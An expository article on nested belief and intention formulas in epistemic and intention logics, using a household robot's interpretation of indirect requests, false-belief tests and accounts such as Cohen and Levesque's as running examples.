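# Nested belief and intention formulas for interpreting what a human speaker means

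## What a nested formula says

Nested belief and intention formulas are a logical notation for what one agent thinks about another agent's mind. An example, put into English, is "The robot believes that its owner intends the window to be closed." AI researchers use such formulas to interpret speech. People often mean more than they say, so to respond sensibly, a machine has to work out what the speaker believes, what the speaker intends, and what the speaker intends it to notice.

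Suppose a person, H, sits in a room with an open window and says to a household robot, R, "It's cold in here." R may conclude at least three things from this, which can all be true at once. To write them down, let B_a p mean "agent a believes that p" and I_a p mean "agent a intends that p become true".

| Formula | In words | What R can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| B_R B_H cold | R believes that H believes the room is cold | Agree or disagree |
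| B_R I_H closed | R believes that H intends the window to be closed | Close it, as help nobody asked for |
| B_R I_H B_R I_H closed | R believes that H intends R to believe that H intends the window to be closed | Comply with a request, or turn it down |

If R's interpretation stops at B_R B_H cold, R has learned only what H thinks of the temperature, and "Yes, it's fourteen degrees" is a good reply.

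B_R I_H closed means that R believes H intends the window to be closed. R could form this belief without H speaking, since a shiver and a glance at the window might be enough. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) describes a customer who asks a store clerk "Where are the steaks?" and gets the answer "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them. This could happen even if the customer had planned to fetch them.

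The long formula represents a request. H wants the window closed, wants R to recognise this, and makes her remark to get it across. Perrault and Allen illustrate the difference with "Can you tell me the secret?" A listener might take this as a plain yes-or-no question, work out privately that the speaker would like to know the secret, and tell it out of kindness. But if the listener recognises that the speaker meant the listener to work this out, the speaker has requested the secret.

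The secret comes out either way, just as the window gets closed either way. The distinction matters most when R does not close the window, perhaps because the paint on the frame is wet. If R merely guessed that H wanted it closed, R can say nothing and H has no grounds for complaint, but if H made a request, silence would be rude and R owes her an answer.

The long formula does not quite express a request, because it does not specify who is to close the window. On Perrault and Allen's account, the speaker also intends the hearer to perform the requested action. Where that matters, "R has closed the window" can replace "closed".

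In a second version of the story, R closed the window a minute ago, while H was in the kitchen. H comes back, doesn't look, and says "Close the window." R believes that the window is closed (B_R closed), but it also needs to believe that H believes the window is open (B_R B_H open). These beliefs don't contradict each other, since one is about the window and the other is about H. With both, R can say "I already have." With only the first, R would see nothing to do and would not respond. H would keep her false belief, and the robot would seem to be ignoring her.

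R could get from H's words to B_R B_H open by using rules of thumb for purposeful behaviour, some of which Cohen and Perrault (1979) list in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*. One is that planners leave out actions whose effects they believe will already hold. Another is that everyone expects everyone else to follow the rules. So R can infer that H does not believe the window is closed, because if she did, she would not have asked for it to be closed. H might still have no view on whether it is open. But a planner who needs to know whether something is true can make finding out a goal, so an unsure H would more likely have asked "Is the window closed?" B_R B_H open is thus a reasonable conclusion, though not a certain one.

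R could be the one who is wrong, since the wind may have blown the window open again. The two formulas don't show who is right, so R should check the window before correcting anyone.

### Why a list of commands is not enough

The simplest kind of voice-controlled robot pairs sentences with actions, so "Close the window" starts the closing routine. Such a robot does nothing when H says "It's cold in here", because the sentence contains no command. It also runs the closing routine whenever H says "Close the window", even if H needs a piece of information instead. In both cases the right response depends on H's beliefs and intentions, but the robot uses only H's words.

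In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018), 49 people gave orders to a robot controlled by a hidden operator. Some ordered meals from a robot waiter, and others told a robot which towers of cans to knock down. For about half of the participants, the robot took every indirect request literally, answering "I'd like a salad" with "Thank you for sharing that interesting fact. Please tell me your order." Of the 295 task-related utterances, 52% were indirect. The rate depended heavily on the setting, at 0.75 in the restaurant and 0.16 in the can task. Participants kept making indirect requests even when the robot took them literally, at a median rate of 0.4.

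Williams and colleagues prepared mostly for stock phrases like "Could you..." and "I'd like...", and a longer list would catch those. H's remark, "It's cold in here", is harder. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) grades requests by directness, from "Open the window" through "Can you open the window?" and "I wish we had some fresh air" to "The air feels stuffy". The last kind takes the listener two or more steps of inference, and H's remark surely belongs with it, since it mentions neither a window nor an action.

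Extending the list cannot make a pairing of words with actions work in every case, because people say the same words with different intentions. *AdaHome* (2026), which describes a smart-home assistant, includes indirect commands such as "I'm shivering", "my feet are cold in the living room" and "I spilled chips everywhere". If a designer attached an action to each, the robot would shut the window whenever anyone remarked on the cold, including a visitor making small talk or H describing the flat to a friend on the phone.

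*Speech World Model* (2025) gives an example of a system that partly works out what a speaker means. Given the remark "It's getting a bit dark in here," Voxtral, a speech model used as the baseline, described the speaker as noticing a change in the light, and added that the speaker might be about to turn on a lamp or might be asking someone else to. *Speech World Model* counts this as a failure to recognise the command. That seems a bit harsh, since the request is among the possibilities Voxtral listed, but Voxtral did not choose between them, as a robot in the room would have to.

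Researchers still treat both window cases as open problems. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026), a test for models that process speech and images together, has one category for needs that a speaker hints at by mentioning trouble, and a separate subcategory for requests based on a false premise. It also includes pairs of scenes in which the core request stays the same but a change in one key condition changes the appropriate response, so a system that relies only on the words cannot pass both.

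Some evidence suggests that people appreciate the extra understanding. In *Can you pass that tool?*, Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025) had 36 people do three physical tasks with a robot discreetly controlled by two experimenters. Those whose robot understood indirect requests rated team performance, trust and human-likeness higher. These ratings are perceptions, not measurements of work done, and interviews suggested that indirect requests suit some tasks better than others.

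### Theory of mind and the false-belief tests

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to others and to reason with those states. Psychologists commonly test for it with stories in which a character comes to hold a false belief. The belief is false by design, because if it were true, a child could answer a question about it by reporting where things actually are, without thinking about the character.

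In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because B_Sally basket is still true even though the marble is in the box. This is a first-order false-belief test. Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2016) report in *Second-order false-belief tasks* that children over about four usually pass it. Younger children tend to say the box.

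In the second-order version, Sally also peeks through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne doesn't notice. The question is now where Anne thinks Sally will look. Sally knows the marble is in the box, but Anne doesn't know that Sally knows, so the right answer is again the basket, written B_Anne B_Sally basket. Typically developing children can usually answer correctly from about age six.

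When H says "Close the window", she is in Sally's position, and R has to pass a first-order test. Braüner and colleagues base their analysis on what they call a principle of inertia, under which a belief persists until its holder gets information to the contrary. H last saw the window open and has learned nothing since, so she still believes it is open. R can therefore reach B_R B_H open without relying on H's choice of words, provided that R keeps track of what H has seen.

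*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that tracks nested beliefs. It has a pair of cameras and a program that records who is present when somebody moves a coloured cube between boxes. Suppose that person A puts the red cube in box 1 and leaves, and person B then moves it to box 2. When asked where A believes the cube is, the robot answers box 1. It uses the same method to answer questions about what A believes that B believes.

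More recent systems write such beliefs out in ordinary language. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), David leaves a mug on a table and Mia puts it in the dishwasher while he is out. The robot's listed beliefs include that David thinks the mug is still on the table and that it is actually in the dishwasher. R needs the same two kinds of belief about the window. A robot with both beliefs need not speak up, however. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) keeps quiet about a person's false belief until it interferes with what the person is doing. H's command would meet that condition, since her request is based on her mistake.

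### Reading the notation

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the window is closed". An operator is a symbol, such as "not", B_H or I_H, that goes in front of a proposition to make a new one. "H believes that the window is closed" is itself a proposition, so we can nest it by putting another operator in front of it, and so on.

The depth of a formula is the number of attitude operators (the B's and I's) nested inside one another. B_R B_H cold and B_R I_H closed have depth two, and B_R I_H B_R I_H closed has depth four. Psychologists count slightly differently. Dissing and Bolander call a belief about the physical world first-order and a belief about another agent's first-order belief second-order. Anne's belief about Sally's belief is therefore second-order, while a child who passes the test holds B_child B_Anne B_Sally basket, which has depth three. Logicians commonly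 allow any depth. *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic* points out that people have an upper limit.

The order of the operators matters. B_R I_H closed means that R believes that H intends the window to be closed. Swapping the operators, each with its agent, gives I_H B_R closed, which means that H intends R to believe that the window is closed. This is roughly how Lorini (2024), in *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, describes an intention to inform somebody of something, though a liar could have the same intention.

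Readers can also infer too much from a nested formula. B_R B_H open does not imply B_R open, since R must be able to recognise when H is mistaken. Similarly, B_R I_H closed does not imply that R intends to close the window. R would first have to adopt H's goal, which Perrault and Allen treat as a separate, cooperative step, and a robot could decline to do so.

The operator I stands for intention, which is narrower than desire. H may reasonably desire both a warm room and fresh air, even when the two conflict. If she decides to pursue warmth, that becomes her goal. She has an intention once she commits to bringing something about, say by getting the window closed, and if R doesn't react she will probably repeat herself or get up. She can't intend that the sun come out, even if she desires it, because she can't bring it about. Early work on dialogue mostly ignored these differences. Perrault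 and Allen treat "want" and "intend" as the same thing, so their "want" is written as I here.

### Where the formulas come from

The B operator comes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the formal study of the field began with a 1951 work by G. H. von Wright, and its foundational text is Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, which interprets belief in terms of possible worlds. The problem was to determine which inferences about belief are valid, since some that look valid are not. For example, suppose H believes that the window is open, and the window is the thing R closed a minute ago. It does not follow that H believes that the thing R closed a minute ago is open.

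Philosophers of language were instead trying to explain what it is for a speaker to mean something. Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that, roughly, the speaker intends to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. This is why R can treat H's remark as a request only if the formula has an I inside a B inside another I.

Planning researchers asked how a program could choose what to say, or work out why someone else had said something. In the late 1970s, Cohen and Perrault proposed treating utterances as part of the same plans as physical actions. Their program's plans therefore had to include goals about other people's beliefs and beliefs about other people's goals, which required a notation in which BELIEVE and WANT could be nested in any combination.

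## The logic of beliefs about beliefs

To use the formula B_R B_H open, R needs to know when it is true and what follows from it. Logicians usually define both using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, including whether the window is open. H believes that the window is open if it is open in every world she considers possible. If it is raining in some of those worlds and dry in others, she has no belief about whether it is raining.

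A model of several agents' beliefs consists of a set of worlds, a record of what is true in each, and one accessibility relation per agent. The relations are easiest to picture as arrows. An arrow of H's from world w to world v means that in w, H considers v possible. Logicians call the whole structure a Kripke model, after the philosopher Saul Kripke. The truth clause for belief is short:

B_a p is true at world w if and only if p is true at every world that a's arrows lead to from w.

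The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the operator this way, and Cohen and Perrault use the same clause for their planner. Because p can itself begin with a B, the clause also covers nested formulas. B_R B_H open is true at a world if the window is open in every world reached from it by following one of R's arrows and then one of H's.

### Following the arrows

In the "Close the window" story, R closed the window while H was in the kitchen, and H still thinks it is open. We also assume that R was sweeping the floor when H left, so H doesn't know whether R has noticed the window. Four possible worlds are enough to model this situation.

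| World | Window | R's arrows lead to | H's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (the actual world) | closed | w1 | w2, w3 |
| w2 | open | w2 | w2, w3 |
| w3 | open | w3, w4 | w2, w3 |
| w4 | closed | w3, w4 | w2, w3 |

In w2, R has noticed that the window is open. In w3 it is open too, but R hasn't looked, so R also considers w4 possible, where it is closed.

Start at w1 with B_R closed. R's only arrow leads back to w1, where the window is closed, so the formula is true.

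For B_R B_H open, R's arrow again leads to w1. From there, H's arrows lead to w2 and w3, and the window is open in both. The formula is true, so R has the belief it needs to answer "I already have."

To evaluate B_H B_R open, we first follow H's arrows, which lead to w2 and w3. From w2, R's arrow leads only to w2, where the window is open. From w3, R's arrows lead to w3 and w4, and the window is closed in w4, so the formula is false. H believes that the window is open, but she doesn't believe that R believes it. If she assumed that R had noticed, we would delete all her arrows to w3, and the formula would become true.

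H can be wrong in this model because she has no arrow from w1 to itself. Nobody can know something false, so in a logic of knowledge every world has an arrow to itself.

### What the axioms assume about a believer

Four axioms are standard. Each describes a kind of believer, and all but K also correspond to a condition on the arrows.

| Axiom | Formula | What it means for the believer | Condition on the arrows |
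|---|---|---|---|
| K | If B_a p and B_a (if p then q), then B_a q | She draws the conclusions of her beliefs | None |
| D | If B_a p, then not B_a not-p | She never believes both a thing and its opposite | At least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | If B_a p, then B_a B_a p | When she believes something, she believes that she does | If arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, one leads from w to u |
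| 5 | If not B_a p, then B_a not B_a p | When she lacks a belief, she believes that she lacks it | If arrows lead from w to v and from w to u, one leads from v to u |

These four axioms, together with the rule that every agent believes p if logic alone proves p, make up the system KD45, which the lecture notes *Epistemic logics* present as "the" logic of belief. The window model satisfies all four axioms for both agents.

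Axiom 5 demands the most self-knowledge. If H has never wondered whether the window frame is pine, she doesn't believe that it is, and by axiom 5 she believes that she doesn't believe it. The axiom is also hard to implement. A program that has derived p can easily add that it believes p, but to apply axiom 5 it must establish that p cannot be derived, and in a rich enough logic the search for a derivation may never end.

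Some systems leave out axiom 5. Cohen and Perrault's list of eight axioms does not include it. In *Eva*, Cohen and Galescu (2023) describe a dialogue system that helps users with tasks such as booking a vaccination. The system reasons with only K, D and 4. If Eva fails to prove a statement, it does not conclude that the statement is false.

Cohen and Perrault's last axiom matters most for nesting. It states that all agents believe that all agents believe the other seven. R can therefore work out what follows from the beliefs R attributes to H. If R believes that H believes p, and that H believes that p implies q, then R can conclude that H believes q, so B_R B_H q holds.

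### Knowing whether and knowing what

R often needs to represent that H has information that R lacks. Suppose R wants to know whether the front door is locked, and H has just come in through it. R should believe that H knows whether it is locked, which is defined as (B_H locked) or (B_H not-locked). This is stronger than B_H (locked or not-locked), which is true of everyone, including people who have never seen the door. R can believe the disjunction without knowing which half is true, so R can sensibly ask H, "Is the door locked?" Cohen and Perrault's typical case is a telephone call, where the caller can assume that the other person knows whether one object in that person's view is on top of another.

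"Know" is slightly too strong a word, because the definition requires only belief. In w1, H "knows whether" the window is open, even though she is wrong about it. Cohen and Perrault note that a stricter version, due to James Allen, also requires the belief to be true.

Expressing "knowing what" requires a quantifier. Agent a knows what has property P if there is an x such that B_a P(x). The position of "there is an x" is crucial, as Cohen and Perrault show with three beliefs someone might have about another person and a train. Suppose R wants to find the train's gate and is thinking of asking a clerk, C.

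| What R believes | Formula | Should R ask "Which gate?" |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk believes that the train leaves from gate 8 | B_R B_C gate(8) | No, R already has the clerk's answer |
| The clerk believes that the train has a departure gate | B_R B_C (there is an x such that gate(x)) | No, the clerk may have no idea which |
| The clerk knows what the departure gate is | B_R (there is an x such that B_C gate(x)) | Yes |

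If the clerk merely believes that the train has a gate, the gate can differ among the worlds the clerk considers possible, such as 8 in one and 11 in another. Any passenger on the platform believes this much, and asking them would be useless. If the clerk knows what the gate is, it must be the same in all of the clerk's worlds. R need not know the number. R may consider it possible that the clerk has 8 in mind and also possible that the clerk has 11 in mind, so asking the clerk helps. If "there is an x" moves to the front, before B_R, then R also has a particular number in mind and has no need to ask.

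Eva uses both definitions to decide what to ask and whom. According to Cohen and Galescu, several recent planning systems have a "knowing whether" operator, but none has a "knowing what" operator that works on formulas with quantifiers.

Leaving out axiom 5 makes a difference here. Cohen and Perrault describe a request that reaches Tom through a go-between and conveys the assumption that he knows where a key is. Tom may come to believe that he knows, but he still can't tell anyone where the key is unless he has a place in mind. Cohen and Perrault's axioms allow him to believe he knows without having a place in mind. Axiom 5 would rule this out. If Tom had no place in mind, he would believe of every place that he doesn't believe the key is there, so he couldn't also believe that he knows where it is. A person who confidently says "I know where my keys are" and then can't think of the place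 is a counterexample to axiom 5.

### When R gives H too much credit

Axiom K causes a worse problem, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Together with the rule about logical truths, it makes every agent believe everything that follows from her beliefs, however long the proof.

Suppose H knows that her heating switches itself off whenever the window is open. She hears the radiator running but doesn't infer that the window is closed, and says "Close the window." R uses axiom K to draw the inference for her, concluding that H believes the window is closed, and by axiom D that she doesn't believe it is open. R therefore can't explain her command as a mistake about the window. It may look for another window or decide that she is joking, instead of correctly answering "I already have."

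R can't repair this by adding the belief that the window is open to its picture of H. H would then believe that the window is open, that the heating goes off whenever the window is open, and that the heating is on, and no possible world makes all three true. H would therefore have no accessible worlds, which axiom D forbids. Without D, H would believe every proposition, since a claim about all her accessible worlds is trivially true when she has none.

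Many researchers accept the problem to keep the theory simple. Cohen and Perrault write that the logic should clearly be weakened, but use it anyway. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, concede that normal humans don't draw every conclusion, but suggest that the idealisation suits organisations and more strategic actors. This is little help to R, because its user is neither. Limited computing time doesn't solve the problem either. A real program runs out of time long before it has drawn every conclusion, but the point at which R stops has nothing to do with how much H has worked out.

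Other researchers change the definition of belief. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways to do it:

- On the syntactic approach, an agent believes exactly the formulas on a list.
- On the awareness approach, she believes p if p is true in all her accessible worlds and p is also on a list of formulas she is aware of.
- On the algorithmic approach, she believes p if a procedure that stands for her reasoning answers "Yes" when given p.
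- On the impossible-worlds approach, her arrows can lead to worlds where the laws of logic fail.

The syntactic approach handles H easily, because R can list her three beliefs and leave out their consequences. But then R can't infer anything further about her, not even that she believes it is raining if she believes that the window is open and it is raining. Halpern and Pucella prove that, for any finite set of formulas, the basic versions of all four approaches can represent an agent who believes exactly those formulas. So no axiom about belief holds in general, not even 4.

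Restoring axiom D's requirement that an agent consider at least one genuine world possible brings back some structure, but H becomes a problem again. Halpern and Pucella's results imply that awareness can then represent someone who fails to notice that the window must be closed, but not someone who also believes that it is open. Impossible worlds can represent the second person only if every world she considers possible is an impossible one. The algorithmic approach seems the most natural fit for R, which could give H a procedure that takes one or two obvious steps and then stops. We would still have to find out which steps H takes, because the logic doesn't determine them.

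Philosophers call an account of belief hyperintensional if it can distinguish between sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds. "The heating is off whenever the window is open" and "The window is closed whenever the heating is on" are true in the same worlds, but H could well believe one without having thought of the other. Standard possible-worlds semantics cannot make such distinctions. A hyperintensional account can, but it gives up a simple definition of a proposition, and its designer has to decide which differences in wording matter. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes hyperintensionality as a natural solution to logical omniscience, and treats the task as balancing idealisation against the agents' logical ability.

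### Proofs instead of worlds

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic built for machine ethics, defines each operator by its rules of inference rather than by possible worlds. Under one of these rules, if a speaker communicates p to a hearer, the hearer believes that the speaker believes p.

The calculus treats belief contexts as opaque, so ordinary logic can't be used to replace "the window" with "the thing R closed a minute ago" inside them. A program that treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate allows such substitutions. Suppose its premises are that an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, that Moe is the owner, and that the agent doesn't know that Moe is the killer. The program can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" in the first premise and conclude that the agent knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the third.

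Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this with a technique described in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019). The program first replaces every formula that begins with an operator such as B with a single meaningless symbol. It then passes the result to an ordinary theorem prover, which can't substitute "Moe" into a symbol with no parts. If that prover finds no proof, the program restores the formulas, applies the rules for belief, reasons forward inside each agent's beliefs, and tries again. It calls itself to handle beliefs inside beliefs.

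In *Toward Formalizing Teleportation of Pedagogical Artificial Agents*, Angel, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018) applied ShadowProver to a teaching agent that moves from one device to another. A supervising system had to prove that a student would believe the two embodiments were the same agent. The student perceives that each embodiment believes her watch has stopped, and she believes that agents who share such a belief about a personal object are identical. ShadowProver derived the student's conclusion from these assumptions in about 2.8 seconds.

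Opacity does not solve the problem of logical omniscience, however. In both these calculi an agent believes whatever can be proved from her beliefs, so R would misjudge H exactly as before. Possible worlds can also handle the knife example, by letting somebody else own the knife in some of the agent's worlds, so the example is not an argument against them.

The calculi also lack possible-world models. In the window example, world w4 shows at once why B_H B_R open is false. Without worlds, R knows only that it has not yet found a proof of the formula. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave it to future work to show that their algorithm is sound and complete.

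### A proof inside a proof

It would be a mistake to get rid of axiom K altogether, because agents who reason about each other need it. Braüner and colleagues demonstrate this with the false-belief tests. They use hybrid logic, which adds an operator for taking up a particular agent's point of view. A child who passes the first-order test adopts Sally's perspective, reasons there, and comes back with the result:

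1. Sally saw the marble in the basket, so she believed it was there.
2. She saw that nobody moved it at that time, so she had no belief that anyone had.
3. By inertia, she still believed that it was in the basket a moment later.
4. She did not see Anne move it, so she did not come to believe that it had moved.
5. By inertia again, she believes that it is in the basket now.

The proof uses only rules about how beliefs form and persist, plus one rule for switching perspective. None of its steps involves logically deriving one of Sally's beliefs from another.

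In the second-order version, where Sally secretly peeks, the child has to work out what Anne thinks Sally thinks. Anne saw that Sally saw the marble in the basket and that Sally saw nobody move it at first. She has wrongly concluded that Sally did not see the later move. So Anne believes all three of the premises from which the child started in the first-order test. The child can repeat the five steps word for word as Anne's reasoning about Sally, ending with "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket." To put "Anne believes that" in front, the child needs one more rule: if an agent believes some premises, and a conclusion follows from them, the agent believes the conclusion. The complete proof therefore contains the whole first-order proof.

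The additional rule is another form of axiom K, so it also leads to logical omniscience. But if R only kept a list of Anne's beliefs, it would have her three premises and could not infer where she expects Sally to look. R needs to assume that people draw some of the logical consequences of their beliefs but not all of them, and none of the standard axioms specifies which ones.

Braüner and colleagues conclude that children learn something new between the two tests: to treat beliefs as things they can reason with. An opposing view is that older children can simply handle more complexity. The need for a new rule supports Braüner and colleagues' conclusion only if children reason roughly as the proofs do, which the logic alone can't establish. The researchers also suspect that a child who has the rule has nothing more to learn, since it applies at every depth.

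Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) report in *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks* that ShadowProver, an automated prover, can solve false-belief tasks of any level. At level three, Anne secretly sees Sally peeking, and the formula to prove is B_Anne B_Sally B_Anne B_Sally basket.

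## The logic of intention

So far, the symbol I has had only an informal meaning. To reason with B_R I_H closed, R also needs to know what follows from an intention and when it ends.

Belief and desire are not enough to define intention. Suppose a robot always does whatever best serves its current desires, given its beliefs. H asks it to close the window and it sets off. Halfway there it notices some crumbs, compares a clean floor with a warm room, and turns back for the broom. Then it feels the draught and turns round again. Each decision is reasonable, but the robot finishes neither task. An intention commits the robot to one task, so that it can stop deliberating and act. Rao and Georgeff (1995) therefore describe belief, desire and intention as separate states that represent, respectively, an agent's information, motivation and deliberation.

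Intending to do something also takes more than believing that one will do it. James Allen once defined intention as the belief that one will carry out a plan containing the action. Singh, in *Intentions*, objects that an agent can believe it will do something without being committed to trying again if it fails. R may believe that it will scratch the floor on its way to the window without intending to.

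The philosopher Michael Bratman described three roles that intentions play and desires do not:

- **Posing problems.** Once R intends to close the window, it has to find a way to do it, such as reaching the latch.
- **Screening out options.** While R intends to close the window now, it can't also intend to spend the next hour airing the room.
- **Controlling conduct.** R keeps track of whether it has succeeded. If the window sticks, R tries again or tries something else.

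The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. One can occur without another. In an example of Singh's, someone who intends to load a photocopier picks up a particular ream of paper intentionally, but never intended in advance to use that one. The logics below are mainly about intention for the future.

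### Choosing among possible futures

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of belief, choice and time. Here a possible world is a whole history, with a past and a future. R considers many histories possible and chooses which of them to pursue. R has p as a goal, written G_R p, if and only if p is true in every history R has chosen.

R can choose only histories that it believes possible. This condition, called realism, prevents R from having a goal that it believes can never come true. Oddly, it also means that if R believes it will rain tonight, R has rain as a goal, because it rains tonight in every history R can choose. Cohen and Galescu defend this on the grounds that the agent is accepting what it cannot change. A "goal" in this logic is anything that holds in all the futures R is prepared to pursue, whether or not R likes it.

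Goals can also be fleeting, since R could choose different futures a second later. Cohen and Levesque therefore define a persistent goal, which R cannot give up at will. In the version that Cohen and Galescu use, R has a persistent goal that p, relative to a reason q, if three conditions hold:

1. R has the goal that p be true at some time, or G_R (eventually p).
2. R does not believe that p is true already.
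3. R will keep the goal at least until it believes that p is true, believes that p will never be true, or no longer believes q.

An intention is a persistent goal to have done something. "R intends to close the window because H wants it closed" means that R doesn't believe it has closed the window yet, and that R eventually closes it in every future R has chosen. It also means that R will keep that choice at least until it believes that it has closed the window, believes that it never will, or stops believing that H wants the window closed.

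The 1990 definition also required R to believe, just before acting, that it was about to perform the action. This excludes accidents. If R knocks the window shut with its elbow while dusting, R has closed the window but hasn't carried out its intention. Cohen and Galescu omit this requirement for simplicity.

### When H changes her mind

In the window case, q is I_H closed, so R's commitment depends on the nested belief B_R I_H closed.

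| What happens | What R believes | R's intention |
|---|---|---|
| H says "Close the window" | The window is open, and H wants it closed | R forms the intention |
| R pushes, but the window sticks | It is still open, R can still close it, and H still wants it closed | R must keep it |
| H says "Actually, leave it open" | H no longer wants it closed | R may drop it |

The last row uses "may" because the definition allows R to give up the intention when H has a change of mind, but does not require it. If R believed that it had already closed the window, condition 2 would fail and the intention would end. If R believed that it could never close the window, realism would rule out the goal. But after H's change of mind, R could still close the window and be consistent with the theory, so a designer has to add a rule that R drops any intention whose reason no longer holds.

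The rule should also cover any intentions R formed in order to carry out the first one. If R went to get oil for the window because it intended to close it, both intentions lapse when H says she has warmed up. An intention with a different reason survives, so if R was closing the window because rain was coming in, H's remark would be no reason to stop.

Suppose H merely wavers and says, "Hm, maybe I do want some air." R is now unsure what she wants. Under the 1990 definition, R could drop the intention for lack of a reason only if it believed q was false, so it would have to carry on. In Cohen and Galescu's version, R can stop as soon as it no longer believes q. That suits an assistant better, since it lets R wait and ask.

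Grant, Kraus and Perlis list different conditions for dropping an intention in *A Logic-Based Model of Intentions for Multi-Agent Subcontracting* (2002). Their example is a software assistant called PAT, whose user asks at 2:30 for transport to the airport at 5:00. PAT at first has only a "potential intention", which becomes an intention once PAT or its helpers have taken on every step of a recipe for the task. PAT drops the intention if its user says so, if the task becomes impossible, or if a conflicting task has higher priority. Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't mention priority, but q, the reason for the intention, can be any formula, so a designer could include "nothing more urgent has come up" in it. A bigger difference is that PAT's intentions do not persist by default, so PAT has to check at each time step that the conditions for having them still hold.

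### Intending the filling but not the pain

Suppose H intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. She doesn't intend to be in pain, since the pain plays none of Bratman's three roles for an intention. She isn't looking for ways to make it hurt, she is free to accept an anaesthetic, and she won't go back for another filling if this one is painless. Singh repeats Bratman's example of a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes that this will blow up the school next door, but does not intend to blow up the school. A logic of intention should allow for such cases, and the difficulty of doing so is called the side-effect problem.

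Under Cohen and Levesque's realism condition, the pain is one of H's goals, because she can choose only among the futures she considers possible, and having the filling hurts in all of them. They use persistence to keep the pain from counting as an intention. The goal is not persistent, because H can drop it if the dentist later tells her about a painless method, even though she has not felt any pain and does not think pain is impossible.

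Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this solution works only if H changes her mind at some point. If she keeps believing that fillings hurt, the solution implies that she intends the pain. It also makes what H intends this morning depend on what the dentist tells her this afternoon, which can't be right.

Rao and Georgeff instead treat intention as a basic operator with its own accessible worlds. Each world is a tree whose branches represent the agent's possible choices. For every world H believes possible, there must be a goal world that keeps some of its branches, and for every goal world, an intention world that keeps some of those. So H can intend something only if she believes there is a way for it to happen. But she can also have intention worlds that don't correspond to any world she believes possible. If the filling is painless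 in one of these, she doesn't intend the pain, however firmly she expects it.

Cohen and Galescu reply that the agent may then think some of its goal worlds impossible, which Cohen and Levesque considered incoherent. The complaint is fair, because although the painless world gives the right answer, it doesn't correspond to any future that H thinks she could choose. Rao and Georgeff's agents also intend everything logically necessary and every logical consequence of what they intend. Singh considers this acceptable for designing artificial agents but wrong as a description of people.

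The awareness approach to logical omniscience doesn't help here, because H is aware of the pain. In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Konolige and Pollack (1993) abandoned standard modal logic as a way to formalize intention, and argued that representing the agent's cognitive state directly gives a simpler model.

Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein proposed in 2023 that an intention must at least partly solve the agent's decision problem, the question the agent is trying to settle. In the simplest version of their theory, a decision problem divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete solution, and an agent can intend only what corresponds to a cell or a combination of cells. If H is deciding whether to have the filling, one cell contains the worlds where she has it and the other contains the worlds where she doesn't. "H is in pain" is true in only some of the worlds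 without a filling, such as those where she has a headache, so it corresponds to neither cell nor to both together. H therefore doesn't intend to be in pain.

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue in *Hyperintensional Intention* that cells are still too coarse. In their example, a customer asks a ticket clerk for train (2;13), which leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk has a pile of 48 tickets, one for each train, and is thinking only about the code. But the trains from platform 2 make up a combination of cells, so the cell-based account implies that the clerk also intends the customer to leave from platform 2. Beddor and Goldstein's second version, based on subject matter, has the same problem with this example.

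In another case, a patient's treatment gives him a 50% chance of keeping his teeth. He intends to have a 50% chance of keeping them, but does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them. The two descriptions are equivalent, so a logic that distinguishes them must be hyperintensional.

Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as objects without internal structure, and add a function that specifies which propositions help to solve which problems. An agent intends p if p is a partial solution to the problem the agent is working on and is true in every world that satisfies the agent's intentions. Intentions are still consistent, and an agent that intends p and intends q still intends both together. An agent also intends a necessary consequence of what it intends if the consequence is a partial solution to the same problem. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their axioms are sound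 and complete.

However, the modeller has to decide what counts as a partial solution. Suppose the bomber thought long and hard about the school before taking off. He intends to destroy it if the modeller treats its fate as part of the bomber's decision problem, but not if the modeller treats it as something he merely took into account. The logic can't determine which treatment is right. It also has no belief operator yet, so it can't express B_R I_H closed.

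### Criticisms and repairs

Singh published three other criticisms of the 1990 definition in 1992. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger try to answer them in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007).

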